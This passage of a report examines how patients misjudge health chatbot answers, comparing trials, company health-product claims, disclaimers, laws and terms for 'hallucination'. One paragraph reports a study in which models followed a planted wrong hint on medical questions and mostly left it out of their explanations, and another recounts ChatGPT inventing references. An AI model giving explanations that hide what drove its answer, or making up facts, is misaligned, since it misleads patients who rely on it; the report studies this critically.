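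One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. The AI answer was that surgery might improve the condition but that "this is not guaranteed". That answer looks careful and reasonable to a reader who knows neither medical term.

The comparison with doctors probably makes the AI look better than it is. The HealthTap doctors wrote hurriedly, and one answer about taping fingers has several typing errors, so some participants may have been rating the writing rather than the medical advice. The "low accuracy" group could also include answers that physicians had marked "maybe" rather than "no". Comparing the two groups of AI answers is more useful. Their medical quality differed greatly, but the share that participants judged valid differed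 by only eight percentage points. Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 is old and that participants only imagined being the patient. Newer models make fewer errors, but there is little reason to expect the remaining ones to be easier to notice.

### Which errors people catch

People do notice some bad advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about five common health problems, ten with accurate replies and five with inaccurate ones. Participants trusted the inaccurate replies about two points less on a seven-point scale, but 11% to 36% of them, depending on the reply, judged an inaccurate reply to be accurate.

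| Subject of the inaccurate reply | Intended tone | Judged accurate | Neutral | Judged inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Confident | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.5% |
| Child with high fever | Confident | 17.4% | 11.3% | 71.3% |
| Rash | Confident | 21.7% | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 27.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | 35.7% | 22.6% | 41.7% |

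In Denecke and Gabarron's study, participants caught the heartburn error most often and missed the chest pain error more often than most of the others. These results don't fit well with their suggestion that false reassurance is easier to detect for chest pain and children's fevers, which people know can be dangerous, than for rashes and heartburn. The wording of the replies may explain more. The heartburn reply told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is "never dangerous", a sweeping claim that many people would question. The headache reply put the symptoms down to "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water, which is what many people would have told themselves.

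The two tentative replies were also the two that most people believed. A word like "probably" may make bad advice easier to accept, but this study can't show that, because the researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently.

Participants did not rate tentatively worded replies as less confident. On average, they gave these replies 5.0 out of 7 for sounding confident, and gave confidently worded replies 4.9. The five inaccurate replies scored about 4 for confidence whatever their tone, while the accurate ones scored between 4.8 and 5.8. Participants seem to have rated replies as more confident when they believed them.

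Almost 30% of participants made the opposite mistake, judging one of the accurate replies about a child's fever to be inaccurate. In real life, this could mean rejecting good advice. Trust was not significantly associated with age, previous chatbot use or self-rated health literacy, so developers can't assume that only inexperienced users need help.

The study has other weaknesses. Denecke and Gabarron decided which replies were accurate without a clinician checking. Participants all saw the replies in the same order and may have become warier as they went on. They also reported only what they would do, which may differ from what someone does when alone at night with a feverish child.

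### Explanations can make errors more convincing

A user who doubts an answer may ask the chatbot to explain it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how much explanations help. They showed 301 people a model's answers to exam and trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the model's confidence, a probability calculated inside the model that chatbots don't usually display.

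Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal numbers therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it was missing from the text people read.

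Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The researchers compared long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) with short ones (34 words) and with a bare statement of how sure the model was (9 words). Confidence rose with each increase in length, but AUC, which measures how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements. A long, detailed answer about ibuprofen may therefore reassure the woman with the sore knee more than a short one, even if both contain the same mistake. Explicit statements such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, unlike the milder hedges in Denecke and Gabarron's replies.

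Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. Being suspicious did not help people who lacked the knowledge to find a better answer.

These were not mainly health questions, and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models found hard. The models got 50% to 63% of them right, so people would probably overestimate a current chatbot by less on everyday questions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives some later support to the finding that explanations don't improve judgement. It also used tasks outside health, and reports no evidence that the style of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

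An explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three models 100 medical exam questions and added a hint that named a wrong option. ChatGPT-5 chose the wrong option in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. The patient who thinks lisinopril thins the blood gives the chatbot a similar hint, and she may take its agreement as independent confirmation.

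Medical training helps people catch a model's errors, but they still miss some. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a model's help. Helpful changes to their answers outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one, but the physicians still accepted some wrong answers from the model. They could also judge whether the cited sources supported the model's answer, and supported answers were more often correct. A lay user can open the same sources but may not understand them well enough to make that judgement.

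### The Oxford trial

In the lay-reader experiments above, people judged answers to questions that someone else had written. Bean, Payne and colleagues let people hold the conversation themselves in a randomised trial run from Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would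 at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, and did about equally well at choosing what to do. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

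The result for how well people chose a course of action matters more for safety, because a patient can go to hospital without knowing what is wrong. On that measure, the chatbots were no better or worse than what people already use.

The trial's figures also show where the correct information was lost:

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
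| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model named a relevant condition, and at least 34 more afterwards. To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely.

In 16 of the 30 conversations, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be. Patients may not know which symptoms matter, and a doctor would normally ask. Describing symptoms to a chatbot is also hard work. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), based on interviews with 15 people, participants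 described thinking carefully about each word to avoid missing anything. Three checked or borrowed medical terms from sources they trusted before typing them in.

In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused too much on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One conversation included part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which would be much use to someone in the UK. Across the trial, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct.

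It isn't always clear whether an error comes from the user or the model. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, because the messages were very similar. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out that only the first participant stressed how suddenly the headache began, an important warning sign. The second answer was still unsafe, because a good clinician would have asked about the onset.

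Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. When asked to justify their choices, two users seemed to treat the model like a person, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". However, some users steered the conversation away from a mistake, so lay people can sometimes manage these errors.

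In the Oxford trial, more than half of the drop came after the model had named a relevant condition, when participants had it on the screen but left it out of their final answer. Incomplete or misrepresented information from lay people therefore explains only part of the drop, although *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the main cause.

A public warning about invented facts might help users reject the models' wrong suggestions. But it would not tell them which symptoms to mention, and it could make them even less likely to accept correct suggestions. Work by Tanaka and colleagues, cited in *ReLay* (2026), suggests that lay readers may also misinterpret advice that experts judge accurate, and then fail to act on it properly.

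### Newer models

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Current models have more medical knowledge, but the trial gives reason to doubt that this alone would fix the problem. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients played by another language model, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

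Chatbots that interview users better should help with what users leave out. In Google's SymptomAI study, Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average. In 517 cases, clinicians compared the chatbot's lists with lists other clinicians had made from the same conversations. The chatbot's lists were significantly more likely to contain the diagnosis the participant had received from a healthcare provider.

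This is promising evidence from people with real symptoms, but it measures only whether the chatbot found the right diagnosis. It doesn't show whether users understood the list, picked the right item or sought the right care, which are the steps where the Oxford participants' performance dropped most.

Other tests of newer models involve no users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) covers models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their accuracy in judging how urgently someone needs care rose from 63.6% to 70.1% when the researchers replaced an exam-style format with messages in the style of a patient. Exam-style tests can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. But because the researchers wrote the messages, the test can't show what a worried person would forget to mention or how they would respond to the answer.

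### Good experience and unequal danger

People judge a chatbot by how well it has answered their questions so far. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, who argue that people form beliefs about language models the same way they do about each other. If a friend is fussy about grammar, for example, we might assume that the friend is also good at constructing sentences, even if we have never asked. This kind of assumption is less safe with a chatbot, which can explain a blood test well and then give the wrong dose of an uncommon drug.

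The errors are often concentrated where they can do the most harm. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test of three models, including GPT-5.5, on patients' questions about breathing problems. The models answered many accurately and safely, but all three made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk scenarios. Someone who mostly asks about a lingering cough could get good answers for months before asking about sudden breathlessness.

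Users also don't find out about many mistakes. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a person whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect a delayed diagnosis with that conversation. Suppose that 2% of answers contain a serious error and that a user recognises one in four of them. After 50 questions, she will have received one serious error on average, but there is a 78% chance that she won't have noticed any. It would then be reasonable for her to think well of the chatbot, given what she has seen.

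In ordinary healthcare, the setting gives people some idea of the danger. A leaflet, a pharmacy counter and an emergency department look different, and pharmacy staff behave differently from emergency staff. A chatbot explains the word "benign" and advises on a child's dose in the same window and usually in the same tone. A general warning strong enough to make a parent check the dose may also make another user doubt a correct definition, but the parent may ignore a milder one.

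## Product claims, terms of use and legal duties

People read a warning alongside everything else the company has told them. If the company promises something like a personal medical team in a launch post, it is hard to correct that impression with a line under the chat window about possible mistakes. A developer therefore has to check its adverts, help pages and terms of use as well as the warning, and the law limits what it can claim in some of these.

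### What companies invite and what they rule out

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space for health questions. In July it launched a successor that can draw on a person's connected records anywhere in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of health conversations among people with early access took place outside the separate space, so a warning placed only in that space would not have appeared in most of them.

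Four rivals brought out similar features in the first five months of 2026. In January, Anthropic let US subscribers connect their health records to Claude. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) announced Microsoft's product in March. That same month, Amazon began to extend its Health AI assistant from One Medical, its chain of clinics, to its main shopping site. Google released its Health Coach worldwide in May.

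All five companies offer, with caveats, to explain medical records or test results. The table draws on these announcements and on three help pages: OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* and Google's guide to its coach.

| Product | What the company invites people to do | The limit it states |
|---|---|---|
| Health in ChatGPT | Select a lab result to learn what it means | Not for diagnosis or treatment |
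| Copilot Health | Talk through what symptoms might mean | Not for diagnosis or treatment, and no substitute for professional advice |
| Google Health Coach | Add medical records and "get insights" | Not for "any medical purpose", and not for a serious disease |
| Amazon Health AI | Ask which allergy medicines are safe with current prescriptions | Not for diagnosis or treatment "without the support of a care provider" |
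| Claude | Connect health records and get test results in plain language | Sends users to professionals for personal guidance |

Suppose the woman with the sore knee connects her records and selects a raised creatinine result. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less well. A useful explanation would include this, and would mention that taking ibuprofen with her two blood pressure medicines is one possible cause of the raised result. OpenAI would describe this as helping her understand a result. Her doctor might call it the start of a diagnosis, and she has no way to tell whether she is reading an explanation or a diagnosis.

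The terms of use don't help patients much. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, deal with medical use in two sentences. OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and users must comply with the laws that apply to medical use. The same terms cover ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for hospitals. OpenAI tells users of that product to apply independent professional judgement in decisions about patients. This seems to contradict the stated intention, because hospital decisions about patients usually involve diagnosis or treatment.

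Google's promotion and fine print differ more. In its announcement, Google says that top performers have a team that includes a medical expert, and continues, "We believe everyone should have this, too, and now they can". In its help pages, Google tells people not to rely on the coach for any medical purpose. It also lets them upload medical records, which the coach can "interpret", according to Google's announcement for New Zealand. Many people with long medical records have the kind of serious disease for which Google tells them not to use the coach. Another of Google's limits, that the coach can't assess photos of physical symptoms, is much easier to follow because users know when they are about to upload one.

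In its launch post, Microsoft offers insights "that you can act on" and presents the product as a step towards "medical superintelligence". The sentence ruling out diagnosis comes at the very end. The general Copilot terms that Microsoft (2025) published in October 2025 described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". ITPro reported that after people noticed this in 2026, Microsoft confirmed that the wording needed to change. Those terms also contain a better warning than most health products have, that responses can "seem convincing but are incomplete, inaccurate, or inappropriate". This warning would be more useful next to health answers, since few patients open the terms.

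### What they claim about accuracy and doctors

The announcements offer other evidence instead of an error rate for patients' questions. OpenAI reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of difficult tasks from clinicians. It also states that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and encourages people to verify important information. It warns that a connected record may still list a medicine the person has stopped taking, which is its most useful caution because it is specific and readers can act on it quickly.

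Anthropic cites tests of medical calculation and task completion, and progress on "factual hallucinations" in its own honesty tests. It also says Claude "is designed to" include disclaimers and acknowledge uncertainty, which describes an aim. To make a claim about the product, Anthropic would have to report how often Claude does these things when an answer is doubtful.

Microsoft's Copilot Health is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. This means an outside body has checked how Microsoft builds and governs the service. The certification does not test whether the answers are right, though a patient could easily think it does.

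Google names accuracy among the principles behind its coach. Android Authority reports that a reviewer at another site found the coach had invented a five-mile run. The reviewer knew at once that he hadn't run five miles, but he might not have noticed an invented line in a summary of an old discharge letter.

Companies also often mention doctors. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians who help write its test scenarios, and physicians tested the connected health feature before release. Microsoft has an external panel of more than 230 physicians, and Google has an advisory panel of clinicians. In each case the doctors helped to build or test the product, and the companies don't suggest that a doctor reads each answer. But someone who sees "developed with physicians" may well assume that a doctor is checking the answers.

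Users of Amazon's assistant can reach a One Medical clinician by message, by video or in person. In January, Amazon described the assistant as having "providers always in the lead", but it answers questions about symptoms at any hour before any clinician is involved. The "auditor agents" that review conversations in real time are also software.

### Laws on saying that the speaker is an AI

California's AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health must tell them that AI generated the message and how to reach a person. The notice goes at the top of a letter or email, stays on screen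 throughout a chat or video, and comes at the start and end of an audio message.

AB 3030 has two large gaps as a safeguard against hallucination. It doesn't require the notice or the contact instructions if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message, however quickly. It also doesn't cover technology companies that aren't clinics or doctor's offices, so it doesn't apply to ordinary health conversations in ChatGPT or Claude. Amazon's position is less clear, because One Medical is a medical practice and the law doesn't address an assistant that a clinic shares with a shopping site.

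AB 3030 also does not directly regulate the content of clinical communications, according to LexBlog. A clinic could send the woman the invented four-hour rule for ibuprofen and still comply, if the message had a correct notice at the top and a phone number at the bottom.

A second California law, AB 489, has applied since 1 January 2026 and does cover technology companies. It bans developers and deployers from using terms in an AI product or its advertising that imply a licensed human professional is giving the advice. Each prohibited use is a separate violation, and the state's professional licensing boards enforce the ban. A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr Patel" would clearly be a problem. It is harder to judge whether a phrase such as "doctor-level answers" implies a human doctor, because that depends on the rest of the page. AB 489 doesn't require any warning about errors.

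California legislators have since considered AB 1979, a bill that would use marketing to help decide which chatbots the law covers. The bill, as amended on 2 July 2026, was still pending, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). It defines a "health care chatbot" partly by whether it is "marketed as facilitating or supporting health services". Companies offering one to help consumers manage health information or a medical condition would have to follow the state's medical confidentiality law. This would protect the woman's medication list, but it would not make the chatbot's advice about it more accurate.

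Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people are clearly told, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. Providers are exempt where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person, though companies and regulators may disagree about when it is. High-risk systems, which include some medical devices, must also come with instructions that state their levels of accuracy. However, these instructions are for whoever deploys the system, and as of December 2026 the high-risk rules did not yet apply to medical devices.

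A notice that complies with any of these laws can therefore tell a patient that she is using an AI without explaining how it can go wrong, as in "AI wrote this message." A more specific warning, such as "This assistant can overlook a medicine on your list," would let her know to check the list again.

### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

Device law can require much more of a company, including evidence of safety before sale, but it applies only to some products. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease is excluded. A separate exclusion for decision-support software covers only tools for health professionals, so it does not cover chatbots that advise patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised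 its guidance on both exclusions in January 2026.

A company's statement that it doesn't intend a product for diagnosis counts in its favour but isn't decisive, because the FDA can also consider adverts and the product's design as evidence of intent. Microsoft calls Copilot Health a "wellness product" when explaining why a US medical privacy law doesn't apply to it. That description fits advice on going to bed earlier much better than a conversation about what chest pain might mean, and the same chatbot can provide both. The FDA's wellness guidance doesn't require a company to warn users about hallucination.

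The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, also looks first at a product's intended purpose. It considers a general language model without medical claims unlikely to be a medical device, but one that a company adapts or directs towards medical use probably is. Under its guidance, a company cannot rely on a general disclaimer if it makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. Of the five products above, the guidance is most relevant to Google's coach, which is on sale in the UK. People there can still ask ordinary ChatGPT what a symptom means, and the guidance gives no standard wording to warn them that the answer may be invented.

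### Deceptive claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against almost any company that misleads consumers, whether or not its product is a medical device. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that affects their choices. Leaving something out can also be deceptive. The FTC considers the overall impression, so a company can't correct a false headline with a true sentence in its terms of use. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, which for health claims usually means scientific evidence.

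The FTC's case against DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot as a "robot lawyer", shows that companies need evidence for claims about what their AI can do. The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, under an order that became final in 2025. A claim that a health chatbot performs at a clinician's level would need the same kind of test. A claim about future "medical superintelligence" is much harder to prove false.

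The closest case on hallucination comes from Texas, under state consumer law. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in a 2024 settlement to explain such figures and how it calculates them. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations.

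In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Like any other claim, a promise about safeguards can be deceptive, but the reported list doesn't include the accuracy of health answers.

### Two views of "not medical advice"

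Companies have honest reasons to tell people that a chatbot doesn't give medical advice. It can't press on a swollen knee or take blood, and it may have only the part of the medical history that the user typed. Helping people prepare for doctors' appointments fits well within those limits, and The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* includes the view that this is a good task for language models. The article also describes physicians' concern that such tools could send people to the doctor over meaningless patterns in their data. Telling users not to treat an "insight" as a diagnosis may spare some of them a needless visit.

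Critics reply that the products invite the use that the disclaimer rules out. Futurism called the caveat on ChatGPT Health "ludicrously self-defeating". Information Age noted that OpenAI's marketing showed people asking for ways to relieve symptoms. OpenAI had reason to expect such questions, since Axios described the new features as formalising what people already did with the chatbot. Even if every user ignores the disclaimer, it helps a company argue that its product is not a medical device, and the company's lawyers can cite it after someone has been hurt.

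A disclaimer can be true and still be there mainly to protect the company legally. A fair test is whether someone could follow it while using the product as advertised. Google's rule about photos of symptoms passes. Its rule against relying on the coach for any medical purpose fails, because Google invites people on the same page to add their medical records. OpenAI's disclaimer falls in between, because a person can learn what creatinine is without asking for a diagnosis, but will probably want to know why her own result is high.

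Even an honest "not medical advice" disclaimer describes the status of the advice rather than its likely errors. If the chatbot overlooks the woman's diuretic, the disclaimer gives her no reason to check whether the chatbot took the drug into account.

### Checking the claims one by one

Before publishing anything about a health chatbot, a developer can list each claim with the evidence for it and cut the wording back until the two match. Applied to the announcements above, the exercise gives something like this:

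| Claim | Evidence the company describes | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians extensively tested Health in ChatGPT | Testing before release | Doctors tested this feature, but they don't check each answer |
| GPT-5.6 models are better at health than GPT-5.5 | Higher scores on HealthBench Professional | They did better on one set of difficult tasks from clinicians |
| Amazon Health AI had to match clinicians on safety-critical decisions before launch | Tests on artificial conversations | It met Amazon's safety standard in simulated conversations |
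| Copilot Health uses credible sources | Checks by a clinical team, with links in answers | Answers link to selected sources but may misstate them |
| Claude acknowledges its uncertainty | A statement of how Anthropic designed it | Claude should tell you when it is unsure, but it may not |

The word "simulated" matters in Amazon's case because, in the Oxford trial, simulated patients got far better results than real people. Each entry also needs a date and a model version. OpenAI has released newer models since its July comparison of GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5, so that claim may no longer describe the models people are using.

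Amazon also makes a promise that no current language model is likely to keep. If Health AI is uncertain about a clinical recommendation, the company states, it will refer the customer to a human "rather than provide potentially incorrect guidance". This works only when the system detects its own doubt. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 draft answers are wrong and the system is unsure about 40 of them. Forty people get a referral, and ten get a wrong answer with no sign that anything is amiss. A more accurate version would be:

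> Health AI is designed to refer you to a clinician when it is unsure. But it can give a wrong answer without detecting the error, and then it may not refer you.

Google's instruction not to rely on its coach for any medical purpose has the opposite fault. Anyone who took it literally would ignore a correct warning about ibuprofen and kidneys. Most people will probably not take it literally, and may then pay less attention to Google's other limits. It could be rewritten as:

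> The coach can explain terms in your medical records and help you prepare questions for your doctor. It can misread a record or mention something that never happened, so compare its summary with the original. Talk to a doctor or pharmacist before you start, stop or change a medicine.

The invented run is some evidence for the second sentence. Google should leave out the first sentence until it has an audit of how well the coach explains real records.

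## Naming and explaining the problem in plain words

When developers explain to patients how a chatbot can go wrong, it is usually better to describe what happens than to use the word "hallucination," as researchers and journalists do. A developer can say that the chatbot might make up facts or leave out things that matter.

### The psychiatric objection

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside cause, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences and that the word wrongly implies consciousness. They also grant that people commonly understand the word and that it conveys that the model has created something.

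Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, objects that "hallucination" is too kind a word. Emsley, who edits the journal *Schizophrenia*, asked ChatGPT for studies linking antipsychotic drugs to changes in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. It supplied five references. One was a real study on the wrong subject, and Emsley could not trace three of the others. When Emsley asked it to check a wrong reference, it apologised and gave another wrong one, then a third. Emsley calls these "fabrications and falsifications", terms the US government uses for research misconduct. Both terms imply intent to deceive, and Emsley accepts that "confabulation" fits better if there was none.

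A third objection is that the term stigmatises people who have hallucinations, as Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) argue in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*. Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo also call it potentially stigmatising, according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, and would rather name the specific fault, such as a "hasty generalization". Hatem and colleagues don't measure harm to patients. But even if the harm is small, developers of health chatbots have a practical reason to avoid the word, which is that it might confuse patients. For example, someone who asks whether a new Parkinson's medicine can cause hallucinations might read under the answer that "this AI may hallucinate".

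### Confabulation, bullshit and other replacements

Psychiatrists who reject "hallucination" often prefer "confabulation", which means filling a gap in memory with a false account and believing it. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) use it for false statements in a model's text. They keep "hallucination" for speech recognition software that writes down words nobody spoke, because that software has a sound to misinterpret. They don't count it as confabulation when a model repeats an error from its training data.

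The term "confabulation" has the advantage of not suggesting deceit. However, *Confabulation* (2024) points out that the term is also an analogy from psychiatry that treats software like a person. Smith and colleagues recommend the term but admit that fewer people understand it.

Researchers have also given "confabulation" conflicting technical meanings. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), it means an error that persists no matter how someone runs the model. Farquhar and colleagues use it for almost the opposite, wrong answers that vary at random when someone repeats the same question, according to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people and models often answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. De Boer and colleagues call this confabulation, while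 *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses it to illustrate a different type of error, in which the right information was available. With meanings this inconsistent, a patient who looked up the word would not learn much about the chatbot.

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed "bullshit" as a name for the problem in 2024. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* explains that they take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, whereas a liar misrepresents the facts or what he believes about them. What a bullshitter says may even be true. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, written for the public in Scientific American, the three philosophers argue that a chatbot produces convincing text regardless of whether it is true.

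The term "bullshit" helps to explain why a model's false sentences sound like its true ones, and it corrects the idea that the model works differently when it gets something wrong. But the term is too strong for current models, because developers train them partly on whether their answers are right. Steyvers and colleagues also found that a model's internal confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers were correct. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports a further objection from Gunkel and Coghlan, that "bullshit" also treats the software as a person.

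The main problem for patients is that the word "bullshit" applies to every answer. The philosophers write that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things". A correct warning about ibuprofen and kidneys would also be called bullshit, so the woman with the sore knee might ignore it.

Hatem and colleagues settled on "AI misinformation" after another doctor objected that their first choice, "confabulation", made chatbots sound alive. "AI misinformation" is easier to understand, but people also use "misinformation" for rumours and propaganda. *New sources of inaccuracy* treats AI hallucinations as a borderline case, because research usually attributes misinformation to human bias, motives or attempts to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all comparisons with the human mind and write of "chatbot mistakes".

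Readers are likely to draw different conclusions from each term:

| Term | Likely idea of the cause | Likely idea of how often | Likely idea of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The system perceived something that wasn't there | In occasional episodes | None |
| Confabulation | The system filled a gap in its memory | When it lacks a fact | None |
| Bullshit | The system doesn't care what is true | All the time | To impress |
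| Made-up information | Something invented the content | Unclear | Possibly to deceive |
| Mistake | A system that usually works has slipped | Now and then | None |

"Mistake" is the only one of these terms that easily covers a missing warning, but it's also the vaguest, because it could mean a spelling error or advice to take a fatal dose. "Made-up information" describes invented facts and references more clearly and is easy for patients to understand. It doesn't cover omissions or outdated advice, so developers need a second phrase for those. "Can make up facts" is better than "lies" because it doesn't suggest that the chatbot knows the truth.

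The wording may also affect whom people blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Petersen and Almor that whether AI is described as an agent or an instrument changes how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. A company that writes "our chatbot can give you wrong advice" at least makes clear that the chatbot is its own.

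### What the public already understands

There is little evidence on how lay people understand the word "hallucination". CMOtech reports a poll for Bospar, a public relations agency, in which only 23% of respondents identified a confident wrong answer as a hallucination. Another 26% blamed bad data sources, and 30% chose coding errors or a filtering rule. The question seems to have confused the error's name with its cause, so some who chose "bad data" may have known the word. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, by contrast, 82% of participants said they knew the concept. People can say they know a term without being able to apply it, and the two groups may also have differed in how much they used AI.

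More people seem to understand the problem when a survey describes it in ordinary words. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Most believed that generative AI at least sometimes "makes up things that don't exist", and 70% said it makes mistakes at least sometimes.

Kelley and colleagues also asked people to highlight words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample messages. About three people liked "AI can make mistakes" for every two who disliked it, while four liked "Verify the results" for every one who disliked it. Some respondents wanted to know how to check quickly, and others asked which kinds of answer were more reliable.

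The survey measured what people liked, not what they did. Its authors work at Google and the Ad Council, which produces public service campaigns. People also liked phrases such as "constantly improving", which may be true but give a parent no reason to check a child's dose. None of these surveys compared different names for the same error, so there is still no direct evidence that "made-up facts" works better than "hallucinations" or "mistakes".

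### Two ideas from risk communication

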